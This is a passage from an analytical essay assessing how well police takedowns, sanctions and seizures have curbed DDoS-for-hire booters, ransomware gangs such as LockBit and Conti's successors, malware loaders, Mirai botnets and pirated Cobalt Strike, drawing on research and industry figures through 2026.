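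Vu and colleagues worked with the police on these operations and had unusually good data. They hosted the warning page that visitors to seized sites saw, so they could record every visit. They also had traffic estimates for the sites before the seizures and for their replacements, weekly totals from 207 booters, and the booters' Telegram channels. To measure attacks, they used the Cambridge honeypots, a separate honeypot network called AmpPot, and alerts from customers of Netscout, a network security company.

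Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most had changed only the ending of the web address. All 11 seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. Customers came back much more slowly. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before December, and two weeks after the seizures their replacements were getting about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, although these rounded figures are more consistent with a loss closer to 80%.

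Three-quarters of the visitors to the warning pages had tried only one seized site, so most customers may not have known of an alternative. Hardly any hid their IP addresses, and none used Tor, the usual software for browsing anonymously. The visitors were mostly unskilled and rather careless, and are probably easier to discourage than dark-web drug dealers.

All four sources show a significant fall in attacks after the December seizures, but it lasted at most about six weeks. Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. Their model gives each event a coefficient *b*, where *e*^*b* is the ratio of actual to expected attacks. For the Cambridge honeypots *b* was −0.499, so attacks were at 61% of the expected level, a fall of 39%. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way and includes estimates for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

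| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Modelled effect, December 2022 | Modelled effect, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, reflection-type (UDP) attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

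In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much over an ordinary Christmas as after the biggest booter takedown up to that time. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures contributed, because of the two years, only 2022 had a significant fall in all four sources, but they treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. The margins of error are also wide, with a 95% confidence interval for the Cambridge honeypots that runs from a 3% to a 62% fall.

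The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any source. The honeypot counts are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect, but Netscout's figures and the booters' own totals make a fall in attacks of more than about 10% unlikely. Vu and colleagues suggest that the operators who were easily put off had already left in December. The May operation was also much smaller, so a weaker result is not surprising.

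Several factors may explain why attacks recovered while visits to booter sites collapsed. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both operations. Most of the recovery came from new small booters, none of which became dominant. A minority of heavy users may also account for many of the attacks. One subscriber's software kept ordering three-hour attacks from a seized booter for weeks, apparently because nobody had noticed the closure.

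### Fake booters and the fear of arrest

Before the December 2022 seizures, the NCA set up several websites that looked like real booters. With so many real booters down, some customers tried to register on the fake sites, which showed them a warning about the law. Officers visited a few of these customers at home. Dutch police had used Hansa to collect evidence, but the NCA mainly wanted customers to wonder whether any booter was safe, and it revealed the operation in March 2023.

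The fake sites received 7,001 visits in about two months. On 30 December they had 1,234, roughly a third as many as all the seized booters and their replacements combined, but within about a week they were almost deserted. Their effect on trust may have lasted longer than the traffic, though it is much harder to measure. Some HackForums users warned each other to stay away from booters because the NCA was setting traps. Few posts expressed fear of arrest, but Vu and colleagues see a real change from five years earlier, when users mostly talked about how little British police could do. The claim that booters are legal had also become much less common.

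Activity in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 messages a week to 300 over two months. Of the 23 operators who never came back, two openly said they were giving up. One tried to sell the booter's source code, and another advertised for freelance programming work. The others left without explanation, so fear is only one possible reason for their leaving. Several booters had closed voluntarily a few weeks before the seizures.

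### What a takedown saves over a year

If attacks would otherwise have continued at a steady rate, cutting them by 20% for six weeks prevents 2.3% of a year's attacks, and cutting them by 40% prevents 4.6%. The table uses the same calculation (the percentage fall times the number of weeks, divided by 52) for the other interventions.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks prevented |
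|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Webstresser closure, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| 15 domains seized, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| 49 domains seized, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks | 2.3–4.6% |
| 13 domains seized, May 2023 | no significant fall | – | – |

To hold attacks down all year, police would need eight or nine operations as effective as that of December 2022 (52 weeks ÷ 6 weeks ≈ 8.7). Even then, 60–80% of the attacks would take place. These estimates are optimistic because attacks tend to recover gradually rather than staying at their reduced level until the final week. The May 2023 result also raises doubt that police could repeat the December effect every six weeks.

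Vu and colleagues nevertheless argue that repeated short disruptions are worthwhile, though they don't expect police to eliminate booters. Each operation makes the services harder to find, advertise, trust and run. If casual customers give up, only skilled attackers will be left, which they would count as a policy success in itself. They also note that booter operations are small compared with drug enforcement, which costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

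The most convincing argument for these takedowns is that they can be timed to the school holidays, when booters do much of their harm. An operation in mid-December that works for six weeks covers the whole Christmas break. The argument that repeated operations will gradually drive away casual customers has less support so far. Visits to the seized booters stayed low, but within weeks there were as many attacks as before.

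### Operation PowerOFF in 2025 and 2026

Police have continued similar takedowns under Operation PowerOFF, a long-running campaign in which agencies from many countries coordinate action against booters. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters and arrested three operators. In May 2025 American authorities seized nine more domains, and Polish police arrested four alleged administrators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* (2025) says that several of the four had run websites seized in earlier operations. Losing a domain had not stopped them, which is a good argument for combining seizures with arrests where the police can make them.

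The largest action came in April 2026, when authorities in 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to customers, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). Investigators had found three million accounts, so the warnings reached at most a small fraction of them, though many accounts may be duplicates or abandoned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026) describes the American part. Officials seized eight domains, searched the servers behind the websites and worked with the Dutch police to run search adverts much like the British ones of 2018. By then the United States had seized more than 100 domains since 2022.

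In September 2026 the Justice Department seized the domain of NightmareStresser, a DDoS-for-hire platform that described itself as the longest-running of its kind. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the platform had more than 550,000 users and that the department had already seized another of its domains in 2022. The platform therefore survived for almost four years after the first seizure.

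Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports figures from the security company Link11 showing 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, and gives police some of the credit. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because more than half of that period came before the April action and there is no estimate of what would have happened without it. The remaining attacks reached new highs in bandwidth and total data, as attackers turned to very large networks of hijacked devices and cloud servers. Collier and colleagues had noticed the start of a similar shift in 2019. After the December 2018 seizures, reflected attacks levelled off, but the booters' own attack totals began to climb again in March 2019, probably because booters were sending traffic directly from hijacked devices. The Cambridge honeypots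 can't detect that kind of attack, so a fall in their counts may partly reflect a change of method.

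## Ransomware groups that return under new names

A booter customer risks about $10, but a ransomware gang has to keep the confidence of its partners and victims through weeks of negotiation, sometimes over millions of dollars. Police can therefore hurt a gang by undermining that confidence as well as by seizing its web address.

Most large gangs offer ransomware-as-a-service. A core group writes the software, runs the servers and recruits affiliates, the criminals who carry out the break-ins in return for most of the ransom. An affiliate breaks into a company's network, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands cryptocurrency for the key. If the company refuses, the gang publishes the files on its dark-web leak site. The core group at LockBit, once the largest of these gangs, kept 20% of each ransom, according to *Unveiling the Fallout*, a 2024 analysis by the security company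 Trend Micro.

Ransomware affiliates have to trust the core group to pay them and protect their identities, and victims have to trust that the decryption key will work. Neither can enforce these promises in court, so they judge mainly by the gang's name. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) explains that large gangs invest in reliable decryption for this reason. By contrast, a small newcomer called Obscura has a bug that makes files over one gigabyte unrecoverable even if the victim pays. A good name attracts affiliates and ransoms, but police can discredit it and governments can put it on a sanctions list.

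### LockBit and Operation Cronos

LockBit extorted more than $500 million from over 2,500 organisations between 2020 and 2024, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). On 19 February 2024 Britain's NCA, the FBI, Europol and ten other partners took over its leak site and the control panel where affiliates built their attacks. Police had already infiltrated the system and copied its data.

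Police then used LockBit's leak site against the group. According to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*, they redesigned the site and posted articles about LockBit there every day for a week. They published a list of affiliates, offered victims decryption keys and revealed that LockBit often kept stolen data after victims had paid to have it deleted. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a personal message warning that police might be in touch.

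LockBit was back within five days of the seizure. Its administrator, known as LockBitSupp, opened new sites on 24 February and listed the FBI as the first victim, but never published any FBI data. Trend Micro found that more than two-thirds of the 95 victims listed on the new site over the following weeks came from attacks before the seizure. At most about 30 were therefore new, and some of the remaining names had recently appeared on rival gangs' sites. In the three weeks after the seizure, Trend Micro found only one small cluster of new LockBit infections, in South Korea, where the attacker asked one victim for just $2,800.

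In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia identified LockBit's leader, known as LockBitSupp, as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and imposed sanctions on him. He had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and monthly LockBit attacks in Britain by 73%. Seized records showed that only 80 of the 194 had ever received a ransom, although they had paid thousands to join.

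Police probably didn't cause all of LockBit's decline. Two leading criminal forums, Exploit and XSS, had banned LockBitSupp shortly before the seizure, and at least one partner had publicly complained about not being paid properly. The 73% figure is also the NCA's assessment of its own operation and covers less than three months. TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024* cites a count by the security company Malwarebytes in which LockBit made more attacks than before, although its share of all ransomware incidents fell from 26% to 20%. But payments to LockBit fell by 79% in the second half of 2024. Payments are better evidence than attack counts because a gang can easily invent victims on its own site.

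Attackers broke into LockBit's rebuilt control panel in May 2025 and leaked its negotiations with victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) lists LockBit among the gangs that stopped naming new victims that spring. In September 2025 LockBit launched LockBit 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. It named 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, about 8% of all victims named on leak sites, down from 20–30% before Operation Cronos.

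About 21% of the 163 victims were in the United States, which had previously accounted for more than half of LockBit's victims. Check Point Research suspects that the gang is avoiding countries that pursue it, but acknowledges that new affiliates from elsewhere could produce the same pattern. If the shift is deliberate, American police have partly protected Americans by diverting attacks to Italy, Brazil and Turkey.

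LockBit's comeback has since faded. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that LockBit named fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and fell out of the top ten in the third quarter. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted four to ten new names a week from early August, down from 26 and 33 in two consecutive weeks of June. The gang can still threaten large companies. SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026) reported that in August LockBit claimed to have stolen data from US Bank, which said it had no indication of a break-in.

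LockBit has been in decline for two and a half years, much longer than any booter takedown achieved, but it is only one gang. Affiliates were already moving between gangs before Operation Cronos. When the FBI disrupted the rival gang ALPHV in December 2023, LockBitSupp invited ALPHV's affiliates to switch. Twenty accounts joined LockBit that month, about twice the usual rate. After LockBit's fall, a newer gang called RansomHub took its place, according to IBM's *Roundup* of the year's ransomware news. RansomHub disappeared in 2025, and Qilin and Akira became the largest gangs.

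### Conti's successors

Conti, which dominated ransomware in 2021, broke up without a police seizure. In February 2022 it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within days someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages, and later its source code. Victims reportedly became reluctant to pay, partly because their money might reach someone under sanctions. In May the United States offered up to $10 million for information identifying Conti's leaders, and the gang shut down within weeks.

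After Conti closed, its people continued working in other groups. Black Basta had appeared in April 2022, before the closure. Royal emerged later that year and became BlackSuit in 2023, and Akira began in March 2023. Karakurt, which stole data without encrypting it, had been running alongside Conti since 2021.

Researchers connected these names to Conti through code, money and people, and each kind of evidence can mislead. Akira's early software skipped the same types of file and folder as Conti's, but anyone could have copied that from Conti's leaked source code. Shared code is stronger evidence when the original has not leaked. In 2023, researchers compared the Linux versions of Royal and BlackSuit and found that about 98% of the functions matched. American agencies later confirmed that BlackSuit was a rebrand of Royal.

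Cryptocurrency payments remain on a public record even after a gang changes its name. The security company Arctic Wolf reported in 2023 that Akira had sent entire ransoms to addresses linked to Conti in at least three transactions, worth more than $600,000 in total. The analysis company Elliptic traced several million dollars in Bitcoin from Conti-linked wallets to Black Basta's operators. Such payments show that two gangs shared people or business, but not necessarily owners, because an affiliate who worked for both could also link their wallets. A transfer of the entire ransom is stronger evidence of shared ownership, since an affiliate would normally have to give the core group a share.

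Gangs find it harder to hide their staff once chat logs leak. Trend Micro noticed that LockBit's affiliate list included "Stanton", a name used by a former Conti specialist in disguising malware. The list also included "Finn", who joined LockBit a month after Conti closed and shares an alias with a leading member of TrickBot, a malware group closely tied to Conti. Trend Micro accepts that the Finn match may be a coincidence, because most names on the list were common first names. Check Point Research traces a man known as Tramp from Conti to Black Basta and then to Devman, a gang that named 82 victims in the last quarter of 2025. Interpol put him on its wanted list in January 2026, and all three of Devman's sites were offline by early February.

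Akira has lasted longest. It has taken about $244 million in ransoms and remained among the ten most active gangs throughout the first three quarters of 2026. The Conti name disappeared in 2022, but Conti's staff and methods probably helped create Akira, one of the most profitable gangs that followed.

### Sanctions on Evil Corp and Garantex

Sanctions on a ransomware gang work by discouraging victims from paying it. An American company that pays a gang on the US Treasury's sanctions list can face a penalty even if it did not know who it was paying. Insurers and professional negotiators therefore check who is behind an attack, which gives a sanctioned gang a strong reason to hide its identity.

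In December 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group that had stolen money from bank accounts before turning to ransomware. In 2020 the group switched from BitPaymer, which researchers already knew, to WastedLocker, which hit the electronics company Garmin that July. It then used Hades, which analysts recognised as a modified WastedLocker, and in 2021 Phoenix CryptoLocker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. PayloadBIN imitated the name of another gang's site, presumably to mislead anyone checking the sanctions list. The insurer CNA Financial reportedly paid $40 million after a Phoenix attack in March 2021 and said it had found no link to a sanctioned group.

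By 2022 some Evil Corp members were using LockBit's software, which already had many users and made attribution difficult. In October 2024 the NCA named a senior member, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, as a LockBit affiliate who had sought at least $100 million from victims. LockBit had denied working with Evil Corp. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Ryzhenkov, and Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut* reports that Britain sanctioned fifteen other Russians for their part in Evil Corp.

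The 2019 sanctions did not stop Evil Corp, but they seem to have made its business less efficient. It had to keep disguising its software and could not build a reputation under any one name. As a LockBit affiliate, it also had to give up a fifth of each ransom, a share that a gang using its own software keeps. Still, as the CNA payment shows, a disguise may need to work only once to be very profitable.

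Unlike groups that return under new names, LockBit kept its name after the sanctions on Khoroshev. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, expects those sanctions to discourage payments to LockBit 5.0.

A cryptocurrency exchange has less need than a ransomware group to hide its identity from customers. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, an exchange operating mainly from Moscow, in April 2022 after tracing more than $100 million in illicit transactions through it, including nearly $6 million from Conti. Garantex stayed open for almost three more years. American prosecutors say it processed at least $96 billion between 2019 and 2025.

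Garantex, already under sanctions, came under much more pressure in March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers and web addresses. They also froze more than $26 million with the help of Tether, the company that issues the most widely used dollar-linked cryptocurrency. Police in India arrested one of Garantex's administrators while he was on holiday there.

Grinex, a nearly identical exchange, began taking over Garantex's customers within weeks. The Treasury says that Garantex employees created Grinex to evade sanctions, and that it handled billions of dollars in transactions within months. Former Garantex customers could recover their balances in A7A5, a rouble-backed token that Tether cannot freeze. The United States sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. Freezing the money evidently did Garantex more harm than three years of sanctions had, but it also pushed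 customers towards a currency that would be harder to freeze.

### What a new name costs

Affiliates and hackers who sell access to company networks have little loyalty to a core group and can leave when it looks compromised. After Operation Cronos, one access seller told buyers that he would not deal with anybody from LockBit. To keep out infiltrators, LockBit removed affiliates who had brought in no payments and began asking new ones for a deposit. Trend Micro argues that most discredited gangs change their names because affiliates can choose from many other gangs.

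A gang using a new name has no record under that name of paying affiliates or unlocking victims' files. In the first quarter of 2026, most of the 21 newly active gangs named fewer than ten victims each. Orova, which appeared in July 2026, named 35 victims in August and two in September. This suggests that starting a gang is much easier than keeping one going, although some of the names may have been disguises that the gangs meant to discard.

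But experienced people can make up for an unknown name. The Gentlemen, which named its first victims in September 2025, was founded by an affiliate who had worked with LockBit and several other gangs. He left Qilin after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. Check Point Research reports that the new gang had about 14,700 hacked network devices that it could use immediately to reach victims. By the third quarter of 2026 it was almost as active as Qilin. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*, the gang's leaked chats showed how little it now takes to build a top-three ransomware business.

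A weak ransomware gang loses most of its business when it changes its name, but a strong one is set back by perhaps a few months. This is discouraging for police, because the strong gangs do the most harm.

### Payments and victims since 2023

Ransom payments have fallen since 2023 while the number of claimed victims has risen steeply. Chainalysis estimated the payment figures in the table by tracing cryptocurrency (reported in CyberScoop, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*). The yearly victim counts come from the security company GuidePoint. TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds* gives the 2025 count and the rise from 2024.

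| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72% | about 4,500 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% | about 4,800 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28% | 7,515 |
| January–September 2026 | – | – | 7,091 (Check Point's count) |

Chainalysis first put total ransomware payments for 2024 at $813 million, then raised the figure as it identified more criminal wallets. It expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million, which would mean payments did not fall that year. Treasury records, which depend on reports from banks and other financial firms, show a similar drop from 2023 to 2024, from $1.1 billion to about $734 million, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026).

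The victim counts probably exaggerate the growth in attacks. Gangs mainly name victims who have refused to pay or are still deciding, so a fall in payments lengthens the list even if the number of attacks stays the same. If gangs attack 1,000 companies, 300 are left to name when 70% pay and 700 when 30% pay. Some gangs also invent or recycle victims, as LockBit did. Even so, there is no sign that takedowns reduced the total. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* reported 520 to 540 victims a month despite repeated police action, and argued that affiliates mostly escape arrest and move on. A year later the average was 943.

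The best evidence for crediting the police is the drop in ransom payments in the second half of 2024, when they were about 35% lower than in the first half. The gangs LockBit and ALPHV had both collapsed by then. After past takedowns, one gang had usually taken over the market, but Lizzie Cookson of Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, told Chainalysis that this time the market "never returned to the previous status quo", as TechInformed reports.

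This case looks weaker when the payments are broken down. A single $75 million payment to a gang called Dark Angels in the first half of 2024 explains over two-fifths of the drop between the two halves. LockBit's $500 million over four years averages $125 million a year. If its income had been 79% lower for the whole of 2024, it would have lost about $100 million, or 28% of the total fall of $358 million from 2023. LockBit was probably earning more than its average by 2023, which would raise this share, but affiliates who moved to other gangs took some of the income with them, which would lower it. ALPHV's collapse must account for some of the rest, though its operators contributed to that collapse by keeping an affiliate's share of a $22 million ransom and disappearing.

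Victims' refusal to pay seems to have mattered more in 2025, when claimed attacks rose by about half and payments did not. The Record lists several reasons for refusing, including better responses to attacks, pressure from regulators and a growing belief that paying doesn't help. Small new gangs also often write poor software, which specialists can unlock for free. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in GuidePoint's own negotiations, the share of clients who paid fell from 50% in the third quarter of 2025 to 21% a year later. But that 21% is only six of 29 cases, and the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000.

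Sophos, a security company that surveys organisations each year, found no such decline. In its 2026 survey, 48% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, close to the four-year average of roughly 50%. If better backups were the main reason for the fall in payments, these victims should be paying less often, because backups help them most. The 48% excludes victims who faced only a threat to publish stolen data. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in an early campaign of this kind in 2021, and argues that such campaigns now bring in much less. Some of the overall decline may therefore reflect a shift towards this kind of extortion, which companies find easier to refuse.

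These figures don't support an exact percentage, but I think enforcement probably caused less than half of the 2024 fall in payments directly and little of the change in 2025. Police also showed that LockBit had kept data it promised to delete, which gave later victims a good reason not to pay to keep stolen data private. Payment figures can't isolate that indirect effect.

### Malware delivery networks

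Many ransomware attacks begin with a loader, a small program that infects a computer and then installs other malware for paying customers. After earlier operations had taken down Emotet and Qakbot, Europol and police from several countries began Operation Endgame in May 2024 against the networks that distribute loaders. They took down more than 100 servers used by IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee and other malware. A second round in May 2025 targeted DanaBot, Qakbot and a revived Bumblebee, and a third that November targeted Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords.

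| Malware | Police action | Seen again |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | December 2023 |
| Bumblebee | May 2024 | October 2024 |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | November 2025 |

IcedID and Pikabot largely disappeared, but IcedID's developers are thought to have written Latrodectus, which took over much of IcedID's business until police targeted it too in 2025.

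Loaders returned under their old names, while ransomware gangs often need new ones. Trend Micro attributes the difference to what customers are buying. A buyer can quickly find out whether a loader gets past a company's defences, but an affiliate has to trust the core ransomware group before seeing any money. An openly available AI model is much more like a loader in this respect, since anyone can test a copy without trusting the person who supplied it.

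Access to company networks has not become scarce either. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ cited by The Record. Darkweb IQ says much of the access on sale is of limited use, so the fall may overstate how easy break-ins have become, and Chainalysis warns that AI is helping criminals obtain access in bulk. Still, prices should have risen if Operation Endgame had seriously reduced the supply.

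### Arrests within reach of the police

Khoroshev and most other leading ransomware operators are believed to be in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Police occasionally catch one abroad. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes the arrest of an alleged LockBit developer, at France's request, while he was on holiday.

Scattered Spider was much easier for police to reach. Its members were mostly young English speakers in Britain and the United States who called company help desks and persuaded staff to reset passwords. They worked as affiliates of ALPHV and broke into the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars in September 2023. American and European police arrested several suspected members in 2024, including a Scottish man in Spain who was later extradited to the United States. A Florida man received a ten-year prison sentence in August 2025.

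The 2024 arrests did not end Scattered Spider. In April 2025 hackers using its methods attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which expected to lose about £300 million in profit. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July. Later that month Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, said it had seen no new intrusions that it could directly attribute to Scattered Spider since the arrests, but that other groups were using similar techniques. In September police arrested two more British teenagers. American prosecutors linked one of them, Thalha Jubair, to about 120 intrusions and at least $115 million in ransoms.

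By then, people claiming to belong to Scattered Spider had joined others using the name ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing and selling data. ShinyHunters was still active in September 2026, when Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspect and Jordan reportedly detained another alleged member. Pogorelec reports that researchers were unsure whether the same people were behind the name or rivals had begun using it.

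A ten-year sentence like the Florida man's interrupts an offender's work for an unusually long time in this trade. But calling a help desk takes little equipment or technical training, so new offenders can learn it quickly. When Spanish and German police dismantled the ransomware group KillSec in autumn 2026, they arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16.

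## Mirai, Cobalt Strike and the policing of copied software

Police could damage LockBit because it depended on its reputation, but they have fewer options when criminals value a program that anyone can copy. Mirai, a piece of malware, and Cobalt Strike, a security product that criminals pirated, are the closest precedents for a downloadable AI model, because both were files that nobody could take back. The outcomes look very different. Mirai's descendants were setting records in 2025, nine years after its author released the code, while the owner of Cobalt Strike reported an 80% fall in unauthorised copies within two years.

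### Mirai's authors and the code they released

Mirai takes over internet-connected devices such as home routers and security cameras, many of which still have their factory passwords. Its operator can then order them all to send traffic to one target. Mirai appeared in August 2016 and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices by the end of September. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, which summarises Antonakakis, April and colleagues' *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017).

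Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai. At the end of September 2016 Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum. The U.S. Justice Department says this ended the three men's involvement with the original Mirai, but other criminals soon built their own versions. In October an attack using Mirai knocked Twitter and Netflix offline. WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing 'botnet'* reports that prosecutors did not believe the three were behind it, because the code was already public. Within seven months of Mirai's first appearance, the operators of dozens of variants were competing for the same devices, and Mirai botnets had launched more than 15,000 attacks.

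All three men pleaded guilty in December 2017. Jha and Norman also admitted infecting more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, between December 2016 and February 2017, so they had continued their crimes after the code's release. In 2018 a judge sentenced the three to probation and community service after they had helped the FBI with other investigations.

The prosecution probably kept two capable offenders from building another botnet, and it gave the FBI some expert help. It did very little about Mirai, since infections had already dropped to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, ten months before the guilty pleas. The sentencing had no clear deterrent effect on booter attacks either. Police also pursued people who used the code, and in February 2017 they arrested a man over a November 2016 attack on Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. Each such arrest stopped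 one user, but the code was still available to everyone else for free.

Liu and Wang (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples of Mirai in *Tracking Mirai variants*. A sample is one version of a file, not a separate botnet, so the number is weak evidence of how many criminals were involved. It does show that people were still working on the code, adding new kinds of attack and new ways to infect devices without the involvement of Mirai's creators.

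### The record attacks of 2025 and 2026

Aisuru, a botnet built on the Mirai code, emerged in late 2024. The web security company Cloudflare (2025) estimated that Aisuru had infected one to four million devices and measured an attack at 29.7 terabits per second. The record rose to 31.4 terabits per second in the last quarter of 2025, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to start a variant called Kimwolf, which could reach devices that a home network normally protects. In January 2026 the security company Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf relied on. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a cybercrime news site, reported that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets had copied its methods by March.

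On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized web addresses and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. Canadian and German police acted against the alleged operators the same day. Together the four botnets had infected more than three million devices and issued over 316,000 attack commands, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named him in February, and according to the criminal complaint he did little to separate his real identity from his online one. The other main suspect was reportedly a 15-year-old in Germany.

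The seizure has no clear effect in Cloudflare's data. The company blocked 130 attacks larger than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, almost all of which came before the seizure. In the second quarter it blocked 805, according to its half-year report (Cloudflare, 2026). The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare (2026) suggests may reflect the police action. That is possible, but a seizure should have its greatest effect immediately, and these attacks rose sixfold in the three months after it. Reflection attacks that use the CLDAP protocol also surged in the second quarter and had almost vanished by the third, so attackers may simply have taken up one method and dropped it again.

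The largest attacks had probably become rarer before the police acted. Cloudflare counted about 1,300 in the third quarter of 2025, or 14 a day, compared with the 130 of early 2026. The 2025 count included attacks with a very high number of packets but less data, though this difference in definition is unlikely to explain all of a tenfold gap. Synthient's disclosure may have contributed to the decline.

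The number of smaller attacks kept rising. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. In August alone it blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of all the network attack traffic it blocked that quarter. New Mirai variants were also appearing. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that turns hijacked devices into relays for other people's traffic.

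Older variants have survived police action too. American authorities disrupted Moobot, another Mirai descendant, under a court order in 2024. In August 2026, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) described an exposed server that held Moobot's source code and records of current attacks.

### Pirated copies of a security tool

Cobalt Strike is a legitimate product for security testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks as a real intruder would. The testers use it to control the computers they have got into. Fortra, which sells it, vets its customers, but since the mid-2010s criminals have passed around "cracked" copies, mostly older versions with the licence checks removed. The National Crime Agency says the free training guides and videos that come with the product made it usable by people with little skill or money.

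Ransomware gangs such as Conti and LockBit used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to spread through a victim's network. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked these copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. One of the worst attacks hit Ireland's health service in 2021, when intruders took over more than 80% of its computer systems. Microsoft also estimated that hackers had used the cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

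On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about threats, permission to disrupt servers that criminals ran with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They could now ask internet providers and national response teams to take the servers offline, which would cut criminals off from the computers they had infected. The claims included copyright infringement, since criminals had altered and reused Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft did not know who the criminals were, which would have prevented a prosecution, but the order required only the address of a server. Microsoft called the action "not one and done" and expected the criminals to try again.

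Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024. In Operation Morpheus, the National Crime Agency and its partners flagged 690 addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and within a week 593 of them were offline. Police took down some of the servers themselves, and hosting companies took down others after being notified. The 86% success rate measures how well the hosts cooperated, not how many criminals lost access for good, because anyone with a cracked copy can install it on another server.

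The pressure therefore had to be continuous. Fortra says it keeps sending notices until a host removes the illegal version, and then watches for it to reappear. In early 2025 the company reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 web addresses. It also said the average time to close a server after detecting it had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Fortra mostly credits automation for the speed, and quotes a Fortra executive as saying the seized web addresses were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction".

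### How far did the piracy fall?

The company that ran the campaign published the 80% figure without the counts behind it. Two security companies that scan the internet for such servers found a smaller change. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) put Cobalt Strike at about two-thirds of the attack-tool servers the company detected in 2024 and more than half in 2025. It attributes the lower share to a "slight decline" in Cobalt Strike detections and to the company's decision to track more tools. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, down from more than 6,000 the year before.

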